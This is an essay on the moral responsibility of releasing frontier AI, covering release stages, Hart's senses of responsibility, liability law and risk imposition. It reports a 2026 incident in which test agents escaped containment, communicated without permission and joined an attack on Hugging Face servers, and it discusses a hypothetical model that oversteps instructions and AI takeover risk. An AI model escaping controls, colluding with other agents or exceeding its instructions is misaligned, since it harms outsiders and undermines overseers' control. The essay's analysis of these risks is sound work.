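# Deploying powerful AI as a moral responsibility, and what it asks of leaders and staff

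## What deployment and moral responsibility mean

The responsibility view is the ethical claim that the people who decide to release a powerful AI system, and those who help them, owe something to everyone it affects, beyond what law and contract require. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far.

People in the field disagreed about moral responsibility for deployment before any of today's models existed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reported that about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of systems they had released. The dispute has since reached the heads of AI companies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Anthropic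 chief executive Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of the most capable models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that would speed up medical research. In 2% of long tasks, the model oversteps its instructions, for instance by changing files the user told it to leave alone. A rival is four months behind. Nobody knows how much faster the research would go, how bad an overstep could get, or whether the rival would be more or less careful, but the developer still has to decide whether to deploy the model.

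### Degrees of release

Deployment, or release, means making a model available for use outside the team that built and tests it. Solaiman's gradient divides release into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Four steps drawn from it (internal use, limited access, hosted access and open weights) are enough for moral purposes, because the most important factor is how much of a release the developer can still reverse.

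Before a company releases a model, only its own staff use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage internal deployment. The paper reviews more than 20 American and European legal texts, some passed and some only proposed, and finds that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). During internal deployment, the developer can easily end access to a model by switching it off or going back to an earlier version, unless someone has stolen a copy. Undoing the work the model has already done is harder. If the example model has helped to write the code for its successor, some of its oversteps may sit in that code. Outsiders have little chance of noticing, since internal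 use, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it, lacks the public scrutiny that pushes companies to repair released systems.

With limited access, the developer picks who may use the model. Anthropic did this earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the arrangement, reports that the company gave the model to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia so that they could fix the flaws. It says that some weeks later unauthorised users had gained access to the model. A developer can close a partner's account, but this doesn't erase what the partner has learned, and the developer may not know who else has been using the account.

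With hosted access, customers or the public can use the model while it stays on servers the developer controls. The developer can watch for abuse, cap requests, add filters, or withdraw the model. But wider use means more oversteps. The example model would overstep in about 20 tasks a month if a company's staff gave it a thousand long ones, and in about 20,000 if the public gave it a million. Withdrawing the model would prevent further oversteps but wouldn't repair the damage already done.

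The last step is releasing open weights, which means the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and users can remove its safety controls. The developer can still publish warnings or a better version, but people are free to ignore them. The need for hardware sets some limit on who can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a component from making it accessible, and estimated that running DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model, on one's own machines took at least $256,000 of equipment. But a developer that relies on this limit can't control it, because prices change and companies rent out computing power.

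A developer can also move along the gradient in stages, using what it learns from each stage to decide whether to go on to the next. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and used the time to study possible harms. This approach depends on keeping the model secure. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access first and the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

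A developer can release next year a system it withholds today, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late because of the delay. Withholding is therefore only partly reversible, which weakens the case for treating it as the safe choice.

### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" is harder to define than "deployment". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that asking what a person is responsible for may mean asking who was at fault, or who acted well, in a past event. It may also mean asking what that person's duties are, as when a parent is responsible for the care of a child. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart identified four senses and used them all in a short story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and analyzes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

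In Hart's example, a ship's captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a post. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. This is causal responsibility, which storms can have as well as people, and the captain blamed the winter storms. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. This is capacity-responsibility. The courts held him legally responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. These are the legal and moral forms of liability-responsibility.

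Suppose the example model, after release, oversteps and deletes a hospital's records. The model caused the loss, much as a storm might sink a ship. The decision to release it was also a cause, since the hospital would not otherwise have had the model. The chief executive who approved the release held the relevant role, and she had the capacity, because she was sane and had read the test results. Deciding whether she is legally or morally liable requires a further argument about what she ought to have done. It is easy to skip that argument by assuming that she is to blame because her decision caused the loss, or that she did nothing wrong because no court would convict her.

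Boxer argues that Hart's account of role-responsibility is too narrow. Hart tied it to a place in a social organisation, which he understood broadly enough to include two friends on a mountain expedition who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But if duties came only from posts and agreements, a chief executive would owe outsiders only what her job included, which might be nothing. Boxer argues that being a moral agent must also count as a role, so every normal adult has a standing responsibility to see that her own actions meet the requirements of morality. Someone who holds the responsibility view will add that she keeps this responsibility when she takes a job.

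Boxer also distinguishes the use of "responsible" as praise, as in "a responsible parent". The phrase "responsible release" usually uses the word in this sense. It presupposes that the developer has duties and takes them seriously, without specifying them.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, makes the deeper criticism that Hart's scheme gives blame too large a place. Gardner treats the ability to answer for oneself with reasons as basic, and a person can do so by offering a justification or an excuse. A justification says that the act was right, all things considered. An excuse concedes that it was not, and gives reasons why the person was in a state, such as fear, that led to it. The developer of the example model might justify a release by the gains to medicine, or excuse it by the alarm that a close rival caused. If the developer withheld the model, it would have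 to answer for that too, to patients.

For a decision not yet made, the most useful distinction is between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty that one party owes another to see that something goes well. *Varieties of responsibility* (van de Poel and Sand, 2018) applies the distinction to people who bring new technology into the world, classing blameworthiness, accountability and liability as backward-looking, and obligation and virtue as forward-looking. The two kinds can conflict, because people who expect blame for a product's failures become less willing to find out about them. An engineer who thinks she will be blamed for a 2% risk of failure has a reason not to run a test that might show the risk is 3%.

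A person can have either kind of responsibility without the other. Suppose the developer hires a new head of safety the day after the example model is finished. Nobody can blame her for the flaw, because she had no part in making the model, but from her first day she has a duty to see that the flaw hurts no one. Now suppose a manager knew of a fix that would have taken a week, left it out to save time, and resigned before anyone discussed release. He is still to blame for leaving out the fix, but he no longer has any say over the model and has hardly any forward-looking responsibility for it beyond telling his successor what he knows.

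Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, discuss how far individuals have a forward-looking moral responsibility for the course of AI. They argue that anyone who assigns a person responsibility for something must also accept that the person should have a corresponding influence over it. A developer's influence depends on how it releases a model. While it hosts the model, it can keep improving outcomes. Once the weights are public, it has little influence left, so it has to meet most of its forward-looking responsibility before publication. Its backward-looking responsibility does not shrink in the same way.

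The sea captain example leaves out a difficulty about control. In other work, van de Poel and Sand observe that some technological risks are impossible to know until the harm has occurred, and that many philosophers assume nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control. The example model is a partly easier case, because its developer has measured the 2% and cannot plead ignorance of it. But the developer might still not know what the oversteps would lead to in a hospital or a bank.

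### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that it makes sense to judge a release as morally right or wrong, not just as lawful or profitable. Few people will deny this. If the developer hid the 2% from the hospitals that bought the model, most of us would call that wrong without checking whether it was legal.

The responsibility view proper goes further, holding that those who decide on a release owe duties to outsiders beyond law and contract. An outsider is someone who has no agreement with the developer, such as a patient whose records a hospital feeds to the model, or the owner of a server that the model strays into. These duties could be fairly modest, such as testing for harm to outsiders and telling them about it. Internal use shows how the duties can differ from legal ones. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage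 catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, whereas Pistillo explains that it remains an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. On the responsibility view, a developer owes care to the people its internal use endangers, whether or not the Act covers that use. Van de Poel and Sand also leave room for innovators to take on more responsibility than anyone could demand of them, which is welcome but falls outside the responsibility view, since that view concerns what developers owe.

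The strongest form of the claim is that these duties can override profit and orders, so a chief executive may have to give up revenue and an engineer may have to refuse work. This does not require every duty to a stranger to outweigh every commercial interest. Someone can also accept the duties but deny that they override orders. A director might hold that the company owes outsiders a warning and an honest assessment, and that once it has given them, the board's instruction to launch is final. The duties can conflict with orders to withhold a model as well as orders to launch one. A board might insist on a launch that its staff think reckless, or it might, for purely commercial reasons, shelve a model that patients need.

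### Responsibility for releasing and the duty to release

Being responsible for releasing a model means having to answer for the decision, whichever way it goes. A duty to release would settle that decision in advance, because it is an obligation to make a beneficial system available. Two directors of the company in the example could accept the claim in its strongest form and still vote differently. One concludes that the company must release now because patients would gain from faster research. The other wants to wait until the figure is lower because people would suffer from the oversteps. They disagree about facts that nobody yet has, and probably also about how to weigh a benefit withheld against a harm done. A third director might propose limited access for a few medical institutes, which would give some patients part of the benefit and expose fewer people to the risk.

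The same thing happens in public. At an event in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety "job one" and told companies not to release a product if they lacked confidence in its safety. He added that market forces were enough and that no new laws were necessary. Altman, at the same event, criticised companies that promise to behave responsibly only if their competitors do, and said, "There should be no qualifier on that." Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* reports both speeches. Both men put safety first, but Huang relies on the market to reward careful companies, while Altman says a company should be careful whether or not its rivals are. Neither remark helps much with the example model. Huang's rule, for example, doesn't specify how confident a developer has to be, or whether 2% is good enough.

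Employees divide in a similar way. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, about staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt that their companies can safely release their most advanced internal models. Some of them want to restrict access. Others question whether the companies should keep training more capable models before safety methods improve, and for them the release decision comes too late in the process.

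Two other positions compete with the responsibility view. On the commercial view, release is an ordinary business decision based on demand and profit, and a developer that obeys the law and keeps its contracts owes outsiders nothing more. Accelerationists think companies should build and release AI as fast as possible. They count delay as a harm in its own right, which would include the months that patients spend waiting for the example model.

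## Why releasing a powerful system is an act with moral weight

The argument for the responsibility view makes four claims about release and draws a conclusion about duty from them:

1. Releasing a model is a choice.
2. The choice foreseeably changes what happens to other people.
3. Some of these changes are grave, or nobody can undo them.
4. Those who choose could do otherwise, and they know more about the model than the people it affects.
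5. So they owe those people care in making the choice, and reasons for it.

The conclusion also needs a moral principle, because facts alone don't create duties. Anyone who knowingly makes a choice that could gravely affect others must take care over it and be ready to explain it to them. Most people accept this outside technology. A woman felling a tree beside a public path knows better than the walkers which way it will fall, so she should look out for them, shout a warning, and be ready to explain why she chose a busy Sunday. She may still fell the tree. If it is rotten and could come down in the next storm, perhaps she ought to, and she would have to answer for leaving it up.

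The argument therefore doesn't settle whether the developer of the example model should release it. Withholding the model is also a choice, one that would foreseeably leave patients worse off, and the developer knows far better than the patients do what the model could contribute. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so the developer might owe less to the waiting patients than to people whose records the model deletes, but it would still owe the patients a reason for withholding the model.

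Releasing a system is a choice, even for a company that could lose customers and investors to a rival by waiting. The threat of such losses makes it harder to hold back, and a large enough loss can excuse a good deal, but companies have accepted delays anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company delayed training runs for its most advanced models after a security incident that July. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Both delays concerned training, but a company that can postpone training can also postpone a launch. Whether a release still matters when a rival would soon release something similar is a separate question about what the choice achieves.

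### Harm that users do

A developer can share responsibility for harm done with its model, though a common objection is that a model is a neutral tool and the people who misuse it are responsible for the results. Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm, enabling it and allowing it. If a man poisons a village well, he does harm, the chemist who sold him the poison enables it, and a neighbour who watches and walks on allows it. A developer whose model helps a criminal write malicious software is in the chemist's position. The chemist probably deserves no blame if he sold rat poison to a farmer who had rats. More generally, his blame depends on what he knew about the customer, what else the poison was good for, and how easily he could have checked.

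Hart, who wrote the story of the sea captain, and his fellow legal scholar Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a second person does harm freely and deliberately, knowing the facts, we normally trace the harm to that person and no further back. On this account, a shop that sells a kitchen knife hasn't caused the stabbing that a customer later commits. But Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In the English case of Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator went out to fetch wallpaper and left his client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in and took jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator still had to pay, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

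Operators of nuclear power plants are in a similar position to the decorator. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that they remain liable for harm third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. The paper infers that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. This goes further than the nuclear rule, which depends on a failure of security, and a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could fairly object.

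A supplier isn't responsible for someone else's misuse of its product when it had no particular reason to expect the misuse and no easy way to prevent it. Developers of frontier models can seldom claim that they had no such reason. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that severe misuse is among the main risks they have publicly pledged to reduce. If a developer's own tests show that its model can help with cyberattacks, and it releases the model without safeguards, it can't claim that the first attack was unexpected.

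The user may also not be fully free or informed. Ramakrishnan discusses a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose estate alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged his suicide. If the allegation is true, it is hard to see how his own part in his death could relieve the company of its responsibility.

Sometimes no user does the harm. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) observes that chatbots affect the world largely through people, who read an answer and decide what to do with it. AI agents, which carry out complex actions with little supervision, are a new kind of actor. Suppose a hospital clerk asks the example model to tidy a spreadsheet and it deletes the patient records behind it. The clerk didn't choose this, and nobody misused the model. A defender of the neutral-tool view could reply that the clerk chose to use an unreliable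 tool. That is fair if the developer told the hospital about the 2%, but then the defence depends on the developer having met a duty to the hospital.

### Behaviour that nobody can predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control its behaviour. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, because their behaviour depends on what they learn after they leave the factory. Neither maker nor operator can predict it, so it would be unjust to blame either of them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Clatterbuck and colleagues also use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a reckless AI agent causes harm and there is nobody to hold accountable.

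The best answer is that a developer chooses to release a system it can't predict, and can foresee the general effects of that choice fairly well. A farmer who puts an untried bull in a field with a footpath doesn't know whether it will charge anyone, but he knows enough to put up a fence. Matthias himself presented the responsibility gap as the result of a decision, since he thought society could avoid it by not using such machines, though he considered this unrealistic. His argument is also about blame after the event. It leaves the responsibility to prevent harm mostly intact, because a developer that can't predict what its model will do has all the more reason to limit what the model can reach.

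This answer shouldn't make developers responsible for everything that follows a release. New drugs and new bridges are partly unpredictable too. It seems reasonable to ask whether the developer could foresee the kind of harm, even if not the details. The developer of the example model has measured the model's oversteps, so it should expect harms like the deletion of a hospital's records. It could plausibly say that nobody would have foreseen a reader founding a violent sect on the model's poetry.

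A developer can also be responsible for its own ignorance. Raine's estate alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o to one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. A company that did this could hardly defend itself by saying it didn't know what the model would do, because it would have chosen not to find out.

Even careful testing won't reveal everything about a model. Ramakrishnan explains that developers often struggle to discover all of a model's abilities before release, and that the most effective ways of drawing them out may emerge only afterwards, when many more people are trying. This somewhat weakens the premise that developers know more than the people affected. They still know more than a patient, who knows nothing about the model, because they at least have its test results. The premise is weaker once a model's weights are openly released, because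 independent researchers can then examine its inner workings and may learn things its developers missed. By then, though, the developers can no longer correct the flaws those researchers find.

### Knives, cars and search engines

Many ordinary products are dangerous. People kill with kitchen knives, cars kill pedestrians, and criminals plan crimes using search engines. We don't usually think a cutlery maker performs a morally weighty act whenever it ships a box of knives, so the objection is that AI deserves special treatment only if it differs from these products in some relevant way.

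Ordinary manufacturers owe care to people other than their customers. A carmaker that knew of a brake fault and kept selling the car would wrong pedestrians as well as drivers. Comparing AI developers to other manufacturers can therefore show at most that AI developers owe no more care than those manufacturers do.

Whether developers owe more depends on what the model can do. A knife does one thing, and the person holding it decides when. Ramakrishnan emphasises that models like ChatGPT's work across many domains and can be combined with other software to act as agents, so the range of possible misuse is vast. That doesn't straightforwardly increase the developer's responsibility. A wider range of uses makes it more likely that something will go wrong, but Ramakrishnan concludes that it also makes misuse harder to foresee and insure against than it would be for a model that only reads X-rays.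 This makes it harder to blame the developer for not anticipating the specific misuse.

Continuing control is a better reason to distinguish AI from knives. A developer that hosts a model still controls it after the sale, whereas a knife maker can't see how its customers use their knives. Because the developer can do more to prevent harm, it bears more responsibility if it does nothing.

A search engine is the closest of the usual comparisons, because the company that runs it has the same kind of control. But a search engine finds pages other people have written and leaves the user to act on them, while the example model can carry out the task itself. For a simple question with an answer on the public web, the difference is slight, and so is any extra duty.

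Ramakrishnan ranks three abilities from least to most dangerous: finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and conducting a cyberattack mostly without human help. They differ in degree, by how much serious harm one can expect from them, and releasing the most dangerous model calls for the most caution and the strongest justification. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a model for sorting email owes strangers about as much as any software company does. The ordinary-product objection therefore holds for that model, but it fails for many frontier models.

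An ability can also become more or less dangerous as circumstances change. Ramakrishnan expects powerful hacking abilities to spread, and thinks it might then often be desirable to publish a model that has them, because defenders could gain more from it than attackers. He calls the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question. If defenders did gain more, a developer would need a good reason to withhold such a model.

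### What reasonable care covers in law

Negligence law is a useful parallel to the moral argument because it requires people whose activities create foreseeable risks of injury to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

A common practice can still be unreasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost because the tugboat didn't have one. Likewise, an AI developer couldn't justify skipping a cheap test by proving that its competitors skipped it too.

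It is harder to say what reasonable care requires when a third party misuses a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. He also imagines a university that carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. Strict liability, which requires payment whether or not anyone was at fault, would make the original developer pay for the theft and probably for the misdiagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds this implausible, at least where the developer had no reason to suspect the university of carelessness.

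Courts have often protected sellers of ordinary goods even from negligence claims of this kind, ruling, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold valid driving licences. Still, Ramakrishnan rejects the opposite extreme, that a developer should never be liable for misuse, as indefensible in both law and ethics. He leaves the exact boundary open, but one of his examples suggests where it might lie. A model gives a user information that helps him kill himself, and the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of his distress beforehand. In such a case, Ramakrishnan argues, the law should leave some possibility of redress.

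He prefers negligence to strict liability mainly because negligence takes account of benefits the developer doesn't get paid for. Suppose a model answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves, it would train the model to refuse far too often, and people with innocent questions would lose out. If it had to pay only when answering was unjustified, it would have less reason to make the model useless. The moral duty of care should work the same way. A developer that considers the harm its model might do but ignores the patients it might help hasn't been careful enough.

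Existing law also has gaps that are hard to defend morally. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was negligent. The consumer would probably recover nothing from the developer, because current negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care so that developers must guard against releasing agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Anyone who thinks the developer wronged this consumer already accepts part of the responsibility view, because the wrong doesn't depend on whether courts adopt that duty.

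### Whether the duty begins before release

If the duty comes from knowingly exposing other people to grave harm, it can apply before a release. An incident in July 2026 makes this a practical concern.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. By OpenAI's account, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of its own research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI had never intended to release it.

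METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or check OpenAI's separate report. The figures are therefore good evidence of what happened at Hugging Face, but weaker evidence of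 how well OpenAI managed the risk.

Every premise of the argument about release also applies to this test. OpenAI chose to run it and to use fewer safeguards than its released systems have. Hugging Face had no say in either decision. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the models, which suggests that it thought they might do damage if they got out, even if it didn't foresee this attack. An internal team also noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of these signs, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. People inside the company had relevant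 information that didn't reach the people who needed it, which is different from the ignorance that Matthias had in mind.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails the company uses for released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it. But if the assessment is correct, outsiders had less protection from an unreleased model than they would have had from a released one.

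Developers should still test for dangerous abilities, because they need to know what they would be releasing. Tests run with full safeguards in place may not reveal everything a model can do. The duty of care before release therefore includes both testing a model and containing the tests. OpenAI had trouble with containment in July.

Legal writers have reached similar conclusions. Ramakrishnan argues that the ways a developer imposes risk on others include using a model internally and failing to secure it against theft. He thinks product liability would miss many of these cases because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. Kierans and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's abilities can endanger people before anyone uses it for a particular purpose, and they want a duty of care that covers development.

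Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt that their internal models are safe to release have been arguing about this too. On 24 November 2026, Axios published "AI employees sound alarm", Mills' report on their doubts, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said researchers have found no technical solution for controlling these models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would leave a great deal of power with a few companies.

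The report is good evidence that such a dispute exists, but it doesn't show how many employees are on each side, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. The headline also calls the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstates the view of the insiders who expect a fix. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

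Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. The July incident supports the claim that internal models aren't necessarily safe, and so do the researchers in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* who warn that internal testing and use carry risks. A company might also have its own reasons for making this claim, since it makes withholding a model look less like a solution.

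A moral claim that mentions only "deployment" is therefore too narrow. A company could satisfy it by releasing nothing, even while its staff used the example model heavily and some of the oversteps hit other people's servers. It is clearer to keep the word for release and say that the duty applies whenever a developer knowingly exposes outsiders to serious risk, whether by training, testing, storing, using or releasing a model. Many legal texts could allow "deployment" to cover internal use too, but that would blur the difference between a model that the developer can switch off and one that thousands of strangers have copied.

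Release still deserves most of the attention in many cases, because it can expose many more people to the system while reducing the developer's control over it. Release is also how most of the benefits reach people outside the company. A developer that uses the example model only to build its successor does not yet help the waiting patients, and may still expose them to some of the risk.

Starting the duty earlier raises the question of how far back it goes. A developer doesn't wrong the public by buying chips or hiring a mathematician. The premises about foresight and control set a rough limit, because the duty grows stronger as the developer learns what the model might do and can still change it. With the example model, the developer had both that knowledge and that control well before anyone discussed a launch. The manager who left out a week's work on the flaw made it harder for everyone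 else to choose later between releasing and withholding the model, and he owed some care to the people either choice would affect.

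## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A developer can owe care to everyone its model endangers and still be allowed to endanger them slightly. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day, and few people think driving is wrong. It is harder to say how much risk a developer may impose on people who never agreed to it.

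### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) takes a strict view of imposing risk on others in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Nearly everyone would refuse. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means an average loss of about 146 days of life, far more than the five minutes saved.

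Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Altman too was hoping for something good at the risk of something far worse, in his case an AI that takes control of the world and perhaps kills everyone. Häggström sees three differences between the cases and thinks they all make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's:

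- The passengers know the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model.
- The stakes are far greater. GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people instead of four.
- The driver asks his passengers for permission. Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

The lack of permission counts against Altman, but the other differences are less one-sided. The unknown risk might be much lower than 1% or much higher, so it is a reason for restraint only if the person taking the risk has to show that it is small. Larger stakes don't make a gamble worse if the possible benefit grows as much as the possible harm. If one of the passengers were dying and the jump would get her to hospital in time, a 1% risk might be worth taking. The example model is somewhat closer to that case, because patients are waiting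 for the research it would speed up.

The comparison also depends on whether a catastrophe is a real possibility. Häggström argues that machines could, perhaps soon, become far better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, and that such a machine might pursue its own goals unless its makers give it human values. He puts the present risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others can contest this figure, but says developers should have to show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. He thinks their safety tests can't show this. He concludes that it is morally impermissible for the leading companies to keep building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. If that is right, releasing such a model without those guarantees is also impermissible.

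He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely but still thought further work highly desirable. The test went ahead. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed, and released it anyway. Neither decision ended in disaster, but that doesn't show that it was right to gamble with other people's lives.

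### Expected deaths

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. Even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he guesses that the chance of this is greater than 10⁻³⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion. Some probability must therefore be acceptable. He considers one in a million:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström thinks developers should take this figure very seriously, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, much as Blaise Pascal did when he argued that even a small chance of eternal reward made it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is valid, and it soon gives strange results. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick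 Bostrom, the same one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a chance of 10⁻³⁰ comes to trillions of expected deaths, which would make it impossible to justify even crossing the street. Häggström leaves future generations out of his argument because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) explains when averages like these are useful. Suppose a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. About 100 fewer people will die each year, because there are enough accidents for luck to even out. Luck can't even out over a single event that might kill everyone. Either nobody dies or eight billion people do, and there is no outcome in which 8,000 die. Averages are therefore a fair guide to the example model's many everyday oversteps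 but a poor guide to a catastrophe.

### The Faust parameter

A person could name the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, instead of adding up expected deaths. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number his "Faust parameter". He defines it as the chance of existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something comparably bad) that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2%. Häggström reports that part of Aaronson's reasoning is that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

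Häggström warns against applying a limit on acceptable risk, such as 2%, to each release separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk of catastrophe with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors may take it with their own models. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases at 2% each | Chance of catastrophe |
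|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 87% |

The cumulative risk passes 50% at the 35th release. Five companies releasing three models a year would reach that point in the third year. To keep the cumulative risk at 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose the danger depends mostly on whether a training method used by every company produces trustworthy models. Then each release that goes well is some evidence that the next one will too, and the total risk grows more slowly than in the table. But a company would need a reason to believe this, and it doesn't control how many models its competitors release.

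Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. No single model will provide all those answers, so it makes little sense to accept the full 2% for each one. The figure also reflects only the risk that Aaronson himself would accept. His neighbour, who might accept much less, would also die in a catastrophe.

The example model's 2%, by contrast, is a rate of oversteps, most of which might do little damage. Nobody has measured the chance that one of them leads to a catastrophe.

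### Why informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine

Doctors deal with differences in what people will accept by asking each patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this practice came to dominate clinical medicine during the 20th century, replacing an older trust in the doctor's judgement. In research, the Nuremberg Code, written in response to cruel Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that some people have also advocated informed consent as a way to make the risks of technology legitimate. Under this approach, an AI developer would have to explain a model's risks to the people it might affect and deploy it only if they agreed.

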